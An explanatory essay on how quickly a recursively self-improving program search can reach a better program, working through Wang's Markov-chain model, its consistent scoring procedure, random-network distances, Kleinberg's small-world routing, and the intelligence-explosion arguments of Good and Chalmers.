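# How fast a recursively self-improving system can find a better program

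## What counts as a self-improving system, and how is its speed measured?

A self-improving system is a program that proposes changed versions of itself and is replaced by those that pass a test. The self-improvement is recursive when the new version also produces the next proposals, so one change can affect the quality of every later change. The process is a search through possible programs. How long it takes depends on how often a proposal is an improvement, how long each test takes, and whether better programs make better proposals.

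Most working self-improving systems are coding agents. A coding agent calls a large pretrained model, the foundation model, and gives it tools for reading, writing and running code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. To improve itself, the agent goes through the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, picks a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into its own source code. In one case the feature was an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a chosen string. The changed agent is a proposal, a candidate program that might replace the current one. It then attempts a set of programming tasks, and its score is the share it solves.

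In the simplest version of this loop, an acceptance test compares the candidate's score with the current program's, and the system keeps the better program. Zhang and colleagues' system instead stores every agent that compiles and can still edit code. In later rounds, it picks a stored agent to modify, usually a high-scoring one. They contrast this with the hill-climbing in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), whose agent also edits itself with basic coding tools.

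*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the foundation model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). A system can rewrite its scaffold or retrain its model without changing the other. Rewriting the scaffold is typically faster than retraining, uses much less computing and is easier to undo. Either change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts, so an agent that gathers notes during one task and discards them at the end has adapted but not improved itself.

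### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. In self-modification, the program changes its code without necessarily improving, as when computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection. In self-improvement, it tunes its performance but keeps roughly the same algorithm. In recursive self-improvement, it "gets better at getting better". Designing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not, because the system would be no better at improving itself afterwards.

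One of his examples is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applying it to its own source code might make it 20% more efficient. A second application might add 3%, and after a few more rounds the gain falls to zero. The figures are illustrative, but in this example improvement stops even though each version of the compiler produces the next. Yampolskiy uses "recursive" in a stronger sense, expecting a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements as it goes on. This builds an answer about speed into the definition. If recursion means only that each new version proposes the next changes, whether the gains grow or fade remains an open question.

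Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide each round into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and adopting it. They illustrate three depths of change with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which improves its patches but doesn't change how it looks for its next improvement. It can change the rule by which it selects examples for its own training, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction, which alters how later versions learn. Or it can rewrite the procedure that revises such rules, for instance by replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Pu and colleagues call a system recursive only if it makes this last kind of change, retains it and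 uses it again in later rounds.

In a coding agent these levels overlap, because editing one's own source code is itself a coding task. A better edit tool helps with both the benchmark and the next self-edit. Zhang and colleagues rely on the key assumption, which they state, that a higher coding score indicates a better ability to self-modify. This assumption can fail because a program may score well but lead to no better programs, while a lower-scoring one may lead to much better ones. Improvement potential here means how good the later programs that a program leads to are, as distinct from how well it performs now. Benchmarks measure present performance, but the length of a long search depends on improvement potential.

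The statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the premise this argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly.

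Chalmers acknowledges that beyond some point a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. At a steady 10% per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains start at 10% and halve each time, it never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

### Three questions about speed

The speed of a self-improving system may mean how soon the next improvement comes, or how long the system needs to find the best program in some set or reach a certain level of ability. The waiting time is the number of proposals between one accepted improvement and the next. The hitting time is the number of proposals until the system first reaches a stated program or level. Both vary from run to run, so theorists usually work with the expected value, the average over many runs.

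Different measures of speed can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a system searches 1,000 programs, ranked from best to worst, by proposing one at random each time, regardless of which program is current and with repeats allowed. If 100 of the programs are better than the current one, each proposal has a one in ten chance of being an improvement, so finding one takes 10 proposals on average. Finding any of the ten best programs takes 100 proposals on average, and finding the single best takes 1,000.

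A system can find the best program only if one exists. A finite search space, meaning a finite set of programs the system could propose, always has a best program or several that tie. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) studied such a space, and its simulations suggest that the expected number of steps to the best program grows with the logarithm of the number of programs. An open-ended search space has no limit and may have no best program, but we can still ask when the system will reach a given level. Chalmers takes this approach when he suggests that superintelligence could mean exceeding human intelligence by a fixed multiple, such as 100.

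A short waiting time is therefore weak evidence of the level a system will reach. In the case of halving gains, the system improves every generation, perhaps every week, but never becomes 50% better than it was at the start. Conversely, a system may go through hundreds of useless proposals and then find a single change that takes it past the target.

### Proposals, computing cost and calendar time

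Each of these durations can be measured in proposals, computation or calendar time. Counting proposals suits theory because the count does not depend on the hardware, but it treats all proposals as equal, which they rarely are. Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it could still edit code. On one of their two benchmarks, they tested the strongest candidates on up to 200 tasks in total. An excellent proposal could therefore use twenty times as many test tasks as a hopeless one, yet each counts once. Total computation includes all the processing used to write and test the candidates. Calendar time is the time elapsed from start to finish.

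The clocks are connected by simple accounting:

calendar time = proposals needed × time per proposal and test ÷ number run in parallel

The run by Zhang and colleagues on that benchmark processed 80 proposals, two at a time, and took about two weeks. Each proposal and its test therefore took a little over eight hours on average (14 days × 2 ÷ 80 = 0.35 days). At that pace, the 80 proposals would take four weeks if run one at a time, or one week if run four at a time, for the same computing cost.

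This arithmetic assumes that the number of proposals stays at 80 however many run in parallel, but the number rises when each step needs the result of the last one. Suppose a target lies four improvements away, each building on the one before, and one proposal in twenty succeeds at each stage. Testing one at a time, the system needs 80 proposals on average, which take four weeks. Testing a hundred at once, it still needs at least four rounds, one after another, which take about 34 hours. Dividing four weeks by a hundred would give less than seven hours, which is shorter than a single proposal and test. A hundred attempts make success in each round nearly certain, so four rounds are usually enough. They use 400 proposals, and so five times as much computing as before. The arithmetic gives the right time if 400 replaces 80. More parallel runs would not reduce the time further, but quicker rounds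 or a route with fewer steps would.

Rounds may get quicker as the system improves. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs one year for the same amount of design work, the next machine needs six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Each generation does the same amount of work, so the process speeds up when measured in calendar time but not when measured in generations. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop such a series, and an ordinary delay may stop it much sooner. If each round includes a test that always takes a day, no round can last less than a day, however fast the designer becomes.

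### Logarithmic, polynomial and exponential growth

For large searches, how fast the number of proposals grows with problem size usually matters more than how long each proposal takes. The table gives the number of proposals for a problem of size n under a logarithmic rule (log₂ n, the number of times n must be halved to reach 1), a polynomial rule (here n²) and an exponential rule (2ⁿ).

| Size n | Logarithmic: log₂ n | Polynomial: n² | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
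|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5 | 1,024 | about 4.3 billion |
| 64 | 6 | 4,096 | about 18 billion billion |

Doubling n adds one proposal under the logarithmic rule, quadruples the number of proposals under the polynomial rule, and squares it under the exponential rule. At one proposal per second, a problem of size 64 takes six seconds, a little over an hour, or about 585 billion years, respectively. Real searches have constant factors, which this notation leaves out. If the logarithmic search needed a thousand proposals for every one in the table, it would be slower than the polynomial search at size 64 but faster at large enough sizes.

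Exponential growth can mean fast or slow progress, depending on what grows. Progress is very slow if the time to reach a target grows exponentially with the target's difficulty. If ability grows exponentially with the number of generations, progress is fast, and the number of generations needed grows only with the logarithm of the target. For example, if ability grows 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations and a ten-thousandfold gain takes 97.

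The choice of n matters just as much, because n can stand for the number of programs or for their length. There are 2⁶⁴ programs that are 64 bits long, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 64. A search whose steps grow with the logarithm of the number of programs therefore takes a number of steps proportional to their length. Trying every program in turn takes a number of steps proportional to the number of programs, which is exponential in their length.

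## How long does the search take when the programs are finite and their proposals fixed?

The logarithmic growth in Wang's simulations depends on an acceptance test that ranks each program by how quickly it leads to the target. Much of Wang's paper concerns whether such a ranking exists and how to compute it.

Wang's model reduces a self-improving system to a finite set of programs, a proposal distribution for each program, and a score. It ignores what a program's code does and how long it runs. The system can start with any program as its current program. At each step, the current program draws one candidate at random from its proposal distribution. If the candidate has a lower score than the current program, it becomes the current program. Otherwise the current program stays and draws again. Lower scores are better here, unlike on a benchmark, because Wang will use the number of steps remaining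 as the score. Every proposal counts as one step, whether or not the candidate replaces the current program.

### A search without memory

Wang grants that a self-improving system should in general be free to use everything it has tried so far. For simplicity, he assumes that each program's proposal distribution is fixed, so a program that has just made a useless proposal is as likely as before to make it again.

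Under this assumption, the sequence of current programs is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because a piece's next square depends on its current square and the dice, not on how it got there. In Wang's model, the state is the current program. That program's proposal distribution and the scores determine its probability of being replaced by each other program, and these probabilities stay the same throughout the search.

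Wang illustrates the model with four programs, of which p₁ is the target. Each row of the table gives one program's proposal distribution.

| Current program | Proposes p₁ | Proposes p₂ | Proposes p₃ | Proposes p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one possible run, the system starts at p₃, which proposes p₄. Because p₄ has a higher score, p₃ stays. It then proposes p₂, which replaces it, and p₂ proposes p₁, which replaces p₂. The search ends there because no program has a lower score than p₁, so nothing p₁ proposes can replace it. This makes p₁ an absorbing state, which is a state that a chain cannot leave.

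We convert proposal probabilities into move probabilities by adding the probability of every rejected candidate to the probability of staying put. From p₃, the system moves to p₁ or p₂ with probability 0.25 each. It stays at p₃ with probability 0.5, the chance that p₃ proposes p₄ or itself. From p₂, it moves to p₁ with probability 0.75, and from p₄, it moves to p₂ with probability 0.58.

The acceptance test uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 1, 5, 6 and 100 would give the same chain, but a different order can change it greatly. Suppose the score placed p₄ second, ahead of p₂ and p₃, perhaps because p₄ does well on a benchmark. Apart from itself, p₄ proposes only p₂, which the test would now reject, so a system that reached p₄ would stay there forever. From p₃, the first accepted candidate would be p₁, p₂ or p₄ with equal probability, so a third of the runs starting at p₃ would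 never reach the target.

### Scoring a program by the steps still to go

To avoid such dead ends, Wang scores each program by its potential for improvement, measured as the expected number of steps from that program to the target. He assumes that a separate measure of quality determines the target. If several programs are good enough, the model can treat them as one, because the search ends when it reaches any of them.

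This definition is circular. The expected number of steps from p₃ depends on which candidates p₃ accepts, and that depends on the scores, which are expected numbers of steps. Wang therefore asks for a consistent score, meaning that whenever program p scores higher than p′, a search run with those scores must take longer on average from p than from p′.

He constructs one by starting at the target and working outwards. The target gets a score of 0, and every other program starts at infinity. Each round calculates the expected number of steps to the target from every program still at infinity, assuming the search accepts only programs with a finite score. The program with the smallest result keeps that number as its score.

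The calculation needs two quantities for each waiting program. Let Q be the total probability that it proposes a program that already has a finite score. Let R be the sum of those programs' scores, each multiplied by the probability of proposing it. Then

expected steps = (1 + R) ÷ Q

The formula for the expected number of steps, E, follows from considering a single step. The proposal takes one step. If the system accepts the candidate, it still has that candidate's expected steps to go, which adds R to E. With probability 1 − Q it accepts nothing and still has E expected steps to go. So E = 1 + R + (1 − Q)E, and solving for E gives the formula. The term 1/Q is the average wait for an acceptable candidate, and R/Q is the average number of steps left after it arrives.

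The table shows the calculation for the four programs, with p₁ fixed at 0.

| Round | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Program that gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 4 | infinite | p₂ |
| 2 | 4/3 | 8/3 | about 3.06 | p₃ |
| 3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | about 3.06 | p₄ |

In round 1, only p₁ is acceptable. Since p₂ proposes it with probability 0.75, p₂ needs 1 ÷ 0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. p₃ needs 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and p₄ never proposes p₁. In round 2, p₂ is acceptable too. For p₃, Q doubles to 0.5 and R is 0.25 × 4/3 = 1/3, so the expected number of steps falls to 8/3. p₄ can now reach p₁ through p₂, in (1 + 0.58 × 4/3) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 3.06 steps on average. Wang's worked calculation stops once p₃ has its score. The last round changes nothing, because p₄ never proposes p₃.

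The finished scores are 0, 4/3, 8/3 and about 3.06. They put the programs in the same order as the scores 1 to 4 did, so they produce the same chain. If p₃ accepted p₄, the expected number of steps from p₃ would rise from 2.67 to about 2.80, so it is quicker for p₃ to reject p₄ and draw again.

Wang compares his procedure with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes through a network. Suppose town A is 2 km from a destination, and town B is 5 km away by the direct road but only 1 km from A. The algorithm starts with provisional distances of 2 km for A and 5 km for B. It makes the smaller distance, A's, final because any route from A through B would be longer. It then revises B's distance to 3 km, by way of A, and makes that final too.

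For large sets, the whole calculation takes time at most proportional to n log n + m, written O(n log n + m), where n is the number of programs and m is the number of possible candidates for each program, summed over all programs. Wang leaves out the efficient version, but the n log n term comes from finding the smallest provisional value n times, which takes roughly log n operations each time with a suitable data structure. The m term comes from updating a waiting program whenever one of its possible candidates gets a score. This happens at most m times, and each update adds one term to Q and one to R.

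### Why the circularity does no harm

Wang proves that a score stays correct once the procedure has made it final, because each new score is at least as high as the one before. In the example, p₂ received 4/3 on the assumption that it would accept only p₁. If p₃ had later scored below 4/3, p₂ would have had to accept p₃ as well, and p₂'s score would have changed.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that if the order has held so far, it also holds in the next round. Let s be the latest score. Take any program still waiting, with expected number E before the update, and let q be the probability that it proposes the newly scored program. After the update, its expected number is

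(Q × E + q × s) ÷ (Q + q)

This is a weighted average of E and s. The procedure always picks the smallest number available, so E is at least s, and so is the average. For p₃ in round 2, the formula gives (0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4/3) ÷ 0.5 = 8/3, which lies between 4/3 and 4. A program that previously could not propose any scored program gets s + 1/q, which is also above s. The printed proof has two sign errors, a minus where a plus belongs and a reversed inequality, but the argument still holds when they are corrected.

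Programs scored early therefore never accept programs scored later, so their expected numbers stay correct. Once every program has a score, the scores produce exactly the chain that the procedure used to calculate them. Accepting a candidate with the same score as the current program does not change the average length of the search.

Many similar problems are harder to solve. *Monotone Causality in Opportunistically Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Gaspard and Vladimirsky, 2023) studies journeys in which a traveller chooses an action at each point, incurs its cost and moves to a random next point. The action with the lowest expected cost may risk moving the traveller to a worse point. The expected cost from the current point then depends on the expected cost from the worse one, which may in turn depend on the current one. In general, a solver must therefore guess the expected costs from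 all the points and correct them repeatedly.

Dijkstra's method avoids this if some best plan moves only to points with lower expected cost. Gaspard and Vladimirsky call this property monotone causality. In Wang's model, the acceptance test guarantees it. A bad proposal uses one step but leaves the current program in place, so the system never has to continue from a worse one.

A result from wireless networking also helps show how good Wang's score is. In Laufer, Dubois-Ferrière and Kleinrock's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multirate Anypath Routing in Wireless Multihop Networks* (2010), a node broadcasts a packet repeatedly until at least one of a chosen set of neighbours receives it. The receiving neighbour with the fewest expected broadcasts remaining to the destination then passes it on. If each broadcast reaches at most one neighbour, broadcasts correspond to proposals, the chosen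 neighbours correspond to acceptable candidates, and the expected number of broadcasts to the destination follows the same formula as Wang's score. Wang does not cite this paper, but its proofs cover this case because they allow the losses at different neighbours to depend on one another.

Laufer and colleagues prove that adding the neighbour with the next-lowest remaining cost to the set helps only if that cost is below the node's own. The best set therefore always consists of the neighbours with the lowest remaining costs, up to some cut-off. With 100 neighbours there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets, but only 100 of them can be the best. A Dijkstra-like algorithm finds the lowest possible expected cost for every node. In Wang's model, this means that no other rule for accepting candidates would reach the target in fewer steps on average, given the same proposal distributions.

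In a course-wiki version of *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, Wang mentions an intuition that the consistent score might be optimal and unique, but proves neither. The routing result supports optimality. Uniqueness needs a further condition, because his definition of consistency allows ties. A score of 0 for the target and 1 for everything else is also consistent, but it makes the system reject every candidate except the target. From p₃ the search would then take 4 steps on average instead of 8/3, and from p₄ it would never end. If every program must have a different score and can reach the target, any consistent score ranks the programs in the same order as Wang's. This follows from a theorem, which Gaspard and Vladimirsky credit to Tsitsiklis and Bertsekas, that the equations for the lowest expected costs have only one solution.

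### The simulated searches

The search can be very long even when the score is the best possible. To see how long, Wang generated random sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) programs, with 10 repeats at each size. The first program in each set proposed every program with equal probability. Each of the others could propose only a random subset of the programs, with random weights. Wang drew the size of each subset uniformly between 10 and 100. He does not explain how he adjusted the subsets when a set had fewer than 10 programs.

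He then calculated the expected number of steps from the first program to the target. If the system kept proposing programs uniformly, it would need n proposals on average, or more than a million in the largest sets. With Wang's score, the number of steps rose roughly linearly with log₂ n, and a linear fit accounted for 98.3% of the variation (R² = 0.983).

Wang also recorded the first program's rank by score among all programs. This rank grew linearly with n, with a reported R-squared of 1.0, so in larger sets the first program had more programs ahead of it but held about the same relative position. A better starting point therefore does not explain why the search stayed short as the sets grew.

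These figures are calculated averages, so Wang also ran the search itself 100 times on one set of 2²⁰ programs, starting each run from the first program. All 100 runs reached the target. Until some did, the number of programs ranked ahead of the current one shrank by a roughly constant factor per step.

Wang observes the logarithmic growth in these simulations but does not prove it. He proves that a consistent score exists and shows how to compute it, whatever the proposal distributions are. Logarithmic search time cannot be guaranteed for every finite set of programs with fixed proposals. If n programs form a line with the target at one end, and each can propose only the next program toward the target, the search from the far end takes n − 1 steps, and no acceptance test can shorten it.

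Even for the random sets that Wang used, an R-squared of 0.983 is strong evidence that the number of steps grows much more slowly than the square root of n, but weaker evidence that the growth is logarithmic. Over the same twenty sizes, a number of steps that grew exactly as (log₂ n)^1.5 would fit a straight line almost as well, with an R-squared of 0.982, while growth with the square root of n would give only about 0.62.

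Wang's paper concludes that the results suggest a possibility of efficient recursive self-improvement. The course-wiki version goes further and claims that they support the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The model gives little direct support for that claim, because its best program is already in the set when the search begins and the search stops on finding it. The simulations therefore measure how quickly a system reaches a fixed goal, and they cannot show whether its ability would keep growing without one.

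### Limits and extensions that Wang names

The score is the most important limit in practice. Wang computed it before each search began, and he points out that this took longer than checking every program for the target would have. A usable system would need to score one program without processing all the others. Wang suggests scoring each program on design tasks whose results the system can check. Coding agents already get their scores in much the same way.

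A stricter approach would have a program reason about its own future behaviour, including later rewrites of itself. Wang cites Fallenstein and Soares, who study this as Vingean reflection, and Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, who treat it as a search for proofs. He considers the problem open and challenging.

He also suggests two changes to how programs make proposals. One is to let them use the history of the search, so that a program could avoid candidates that had already failed. The chances of the next move would then depend on more than the current program. To keep the Markov property, the state would have to include the relevant history, so there would be far more states than programs.

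The other change is to let a program take any program as input and return a suggested improvement to it. Each program would have a separate proposal distribution for every program it might work on, instead of the single distribution it has in the original model, so n programs could need as many as n² distributions. The model could then describe a program that is good at improving some kinds of program and poor at improving others.

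Finally, Wang proposes studying what happens when the score is biased, noisy or inconsistent, as he expects practical scores to be. In the four-program example, moving p₄ up to second place trapped a third of the runs from p₃. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) estimates a coding agent's potential for improvement from the benchmark results of its descendants.

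## Why is that search so fast, and what does the result assume?

Wang's simulated searches are short because almost every program is a few proposals from the target and the score shows which proposals lead towards it. The routes are short because he generated the proposal distributions randomly. He calculated the score by starting at the target and using every program in the set.

### How far away the target is

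We can draw a set of programs as a network, with a link from each program to every candidate it can propose. In Wang's random sets, programs other than the first have an average of 55 outgoing links, each to a random program. An average program therefore also receives about 55 links.

Now count backwards from the target. About 55 programs can propose it directly. About 55 others can propose each of those, which puts some 3,000 programs two links away and some 166,000 three links away. A fourth link would bring in more than nine million programs, but the largest sets have only 1,048,576, so almost every program lies within four links. The count reaches n when 55 multiplied by itself k times equals n, which gives

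links to the target ≈ ln n ÷ ln 55

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 2²⁰ programs this is 13.86 ÷ 4.01, or about 3.5 links. Doubling the number of programs adds only 0.17 of a link.

This derivation is heuristic because it ignores overlaps, since one program may be able to propose several programs already in the count. *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs* (Addario-Berry, Balle and Perarnau, 2015) proves the same rate for a very similar network, in which each program has exactly r links to random programs. As n grows, the typical distance approaches ln n ÷ ln r. The longest distance exceeds the typical one by a fixed percentage that depends on r, which the paper's formula puts at about 8% for 55 links per program and 77% for two. A more detailed approximation in *Average path length in random networks* (Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst) gives an average distance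 of 3.8 links for a network of this size, although it assumes that links run both ways.

### The wait at each link

The number of links is much smaller than the number of steps, because a program with 55 equally likely candidates needs 55 proposals on average to draw a particular one. We can estimate the total for the largest sets by assuming that every program except the first has exactly 55 equally likely candidates. Roughly one program in six lies within three links of the target. The first program proposes all programs with equal probability, so it finds one of these after about six proposals. From there, the current program usually has only one useful candidate, so each of the last three links takes about 55 proposals. The search takes about 170 proposals in all, compared with a million for drawing programs at random.

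In this estimate, the number of programs ahead of the current one falls about 55-fold every 55 proposals, or 7% per proposal. That fits the roughly constant rate of decline in Wang's simulated runs, although his programs had uneven proposal probabilities and so somewhat different waits.

The wait at a link depends on how many candidates a program has, and not on n, so it multiplies the logarithm by a constant. Bhamidi, van der Hofstad and Hooghiemstra (2012), in *Universality for first passage percolation on sparse random graphs*, prove a related result for random networks in which every link has an independent random cost. The cost of the cheapest route between two random points grows as (ln n) ÷ α, where α is the solution of

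ν × (average of e^(−αc)) = 1

Here c is the number of proposals a link takes, and ν is the average number of onward links at each point along a route. If ν is 55 and every link takes about 55 proposals, each doubling of n adds about 9.5 proposals. If each program instead proposed five of its candidates with probability 0.1 each and the other fifty with probability 0.01 each, a doubling would add only about 4.3, because the route that takes the fewest proposals keeps to the likelier links. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Wang's model, where links run one way, a program's probabilities must add up to 1, and the search can take whichever useful candidate comes first.

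Wang also chose each program's candidates without regard to quality, so a poor program is as likely as a good one to have a direct link to the target. This would mean that a crude early coding agent has the same chance as an advanced one of writing the best agent, which is hard to believe.

### The cost of the ideal score

Short routes are of little use to a system that cannot recognise them. A system that accepted every candidate in the same kind of network would wander at random. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that such a walk spends no more than about 1/n of its time at any one program, so it would pass through the target about once in n steps at best, even though the target was never more than about four links away.

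A score unrelated to the links is no better. A program is a dead end if it scores better than all 55 of its candidates, and the probability of that is then 1 in 56. A set of 2²⁰ programs would contain about 18,700 dead ends, and the search would almost certainly stop at one of them without finding the target.

The same logarithm appears in guessing games, where a player can find a number between 1 and 1,048,576 with 20 yes-or-no questions if the person answering knows the number. Wang's score guides the search as those answers guide the player. His procedure gives the target program a score of 0 before it scores any others, so whoever runs it must already know which program the search is supposed to find.

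The procedure also needs the proposal distribution of every program. For the largest sets, the calculation has to process about 59 million links, while checking every program to see whether it is the target would take only about a million checks. A real system would need even more work, because it would have to run each program to see what it proposes, whereas Wang generated the proposal probabilities himself. If a program has 55 equally likely candidates, seeing each at least once takes about 250 proposals on average. Doing this for the whole set would take about 265 million proposals, to speed up a search that takes a million by blind drawing.

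### Short routes that a local search cannot find

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in Nebraska to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts by passing it from acquaintance to acquaintance. The chains that succeeded had between five and six intermediaries on average. Earlier researchers had used random networks to explain why such short chains exist. Kleinberg (2000), in *The Small-World Phenomenon*, asked how people who knew only their own acquaintances managed to find them.

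In his model, people live on a square grid with L rows and L columns. Everyone knows their nearest neighbours and has at least one distant contact. The probability that this contact is a particular person at distance d is proportional to 1/dʳ. If r is 0, everyone on the grid is equally likely to be the contact, and as r rises, contacts tend to live closer. Whoever holds the letter knows where the target and their own contacts live, but not whom those contacts know. The table gives the expected number of steps, leaving out constant factors.

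| Exponent r | Steps needed by any local search |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least L^(2/3) |
| between 0 and 2 | at least L^((2−r)/3) |
| 2 | at most (log L)² for a simple rule |
| above 2 | at least L^((r−2)/(r−1)) |

The simple rule is to pass the letter to the contact who lives nearest the target. It works at r = 2 because a holder's chance of knowing someone who at least roughly halves the remaining distance is about the same at every distance. As the letter gets closer, fewer people live near enough to the target to halve the distance, but the holder is correspondingly more likely to know each of them. The chance of halving the distance at each step is of order 1/log L, so each halving takes about log L steps, and the letter reaches its target after about log L halvings.

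With r = 0, routes exist whose length is at most a power of log L, but no local method finds them. The people who live within L^(2/3) of the target make up roughly L^(−2/3) of the population, so the letter passes through about L^(2/3) people before it reaches one with a distant contact in that area. Without such a contact, the letter has to cross the area from neighbour to neighbour, which also takes about L^(2/3) steps. When r is above 2, the search is slow because distant contacts are rarely far enough away to carry the letter across the grid.

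*Asymptotic behavior of the Kleinberg model* (2009) finds that (log L)² is the true growth rate at r = 2, and that at other exponents the time grows faster than Kleinberg's lower bounds require. These rates describe very large grids. *Kleinberg's Grid Reloaded* (2016) notes that on a grid of fixed size, r can differ somewhat from 2 and the search will still be fast. The constants matter too. For a grid of about a million people, the explicit bound in Kleinberg's proof is about 12,000 steps, but passing the letter only between neighbours would take at most 2,046.

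Wang's links resemble the case r = 0, because they lead anywhere in the set with equal probability. His search still succeeds because its score counts the steps remaining through the entire network, including the links of programs that the system has never run. Kleinberg withholds this information from the letter's holder, noting that anyone who had it could compute the shortest chain directly. A benchmark score is more like a position on the grid, because a system can measure it for one candidate at a time without a map of the network. But the score leads quickly to the target only if the system's proposals are suitably related to it.

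### Networks in which the search is slow

Even the ideal score cannot make the search fast if the links between programs are unfavourable. If n programs form a line, and each proposes the next with probability q and otherwise itself, a search from the far end takes (n − 1)/q steps on average, or about n/q. With 2²⁰ programs and q = 1/55, that is about 58 million proposals, 55 times as many as drawing programs at random. Each link further back from the target adds only one program here, whereas in Wang's sets it multiplied the number of programs by 55. Improvements that each depend on the previous one form such a line.

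A single bottleneck can dominate the search in an otherwise well-connected network. Suppose every route to the target uses one particular link, and the program at the start of that link proposes the next one with probability ε. The search waits 1/ε proposals there on average. If the rest of the route takes a × log n steps, where a is a constant, the total is

expected steps ≈ a × log n + 1/ε

If ε is one in a million, the rare link adds a million proposals to a search that would otherwise take about 170. As long as ε stays the same, the search time still grows logarithmically with n, so a graph like Wang's would show a straight line, only much higher. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the search time grows in proportion to n.

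In the worst case, the system can never reach the target because it starts in a group of programs that excludes the target and whose members propose only one another. Wang's procedure would leave every program in the group with an infinite score. For example, a coding agent that can rewrite its prompts and tools but cannot retrain its foundation model can never reach a target that requires a different model.

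Closed groups can also form by chance when programs have few candidates. In the random networks that Addario-Berry and colleagues study, there is almost always one large group whose members can all reach one another, and every program outside it has a route in. No route leads out, because any program it reached could also get back and would therefore belong to the group. If each program has two links, the group contains about 80% of the programs, a result they credit to Grusho. A system inside the group can never reach a target among the other 20%.

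With 55 links per program, the share outside the group is about 10⁻²⁴. In Wang's sets, the first program can also propose any program, including the target, with probability 1/n each. So with the best acceptance rule, a search that starts from the first program takes at most n steps on average.

### When the score is wrong

A score that ranks programs in the wrong order can trap a search, even when the links between programs would allow it to finish quickly. In Wang's four-program example, this happens at p₄ when the score ranks it second. The table shows how a search starting from p₃ proceeds, depending on the first candidate it accepts, when the score ranks the programs p₁, p₄, p₂, p₃ from best to worst.

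| First accepted candidate | Probability | Result | Average total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1/3 | reaches the target | 4/3 |
| p₂ | 1/3 | reaches the target | 8/3 |
| p₄ | 1/3 | stays at p₄ forever | infinite |

With the wrong score, the average number of steps over all runs is infinite, because some runs never succeed. With the right score, it is 8/3. But the runs that succeed with the wrong score take only 2 steps on average, so anyone who timed only successful runs would conclude that the wrong score was faster.

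Random errors in the acceptance test can partly make up for a systematic one. Suppose that whenever p₄ proposes p₂, the test accepts it by mistake with probability δ, and that all other comparisons follow the wrong order exactly. The expected number of steps from p₃ is then about 2.2 + 0.57/δ, or about 8 steps for an error rate of 10% and 60 for 1%. A system that keeps old programs could also go back to p₃ and try again if it gets stuck at p₄.

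### What the model supports

A defender of the model can reply that the system doesn't have to score the whole set in advance, because the search uses very few of the scores. In the rough estimate above, the system compares about 170 candidates with its current program, so it needs scores for fewer than 200 of the million programs. For each pair it compares, it needs to know only which program scores higher. Trying programs one by one, without repeats, takes about 524,000 checks on average. Estimating one program's improvement potential could therefore take as long as 3,000 such checks, and the search would still be faster. The simulations show that fast search is possible in a well-connected set of programs if a quick and reliable estimate of this kind exists.

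Wang and colleagues compare coding agents with the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. They define an agent's potential as the expected performance of the agent that a search would finally select from among it and its descendants. They prove that a system with the exact value of this potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof relies on strong assumptions: only the final agent's performance counts, tests are repeatable, each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. The theorem is about how well a system uses its budget, and sets no limit on how many modifications the system needs to reach a target.

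Making such an estimate may itself take a lot of testing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) predicted how well edits to a coding agent would perform before running them. Their predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They predicted each edit's immediate performance, which is easier to measure than its improvement potential. Even so, testing the 96 sample edits used to fit the predictor took about 70% of each run's test budget.

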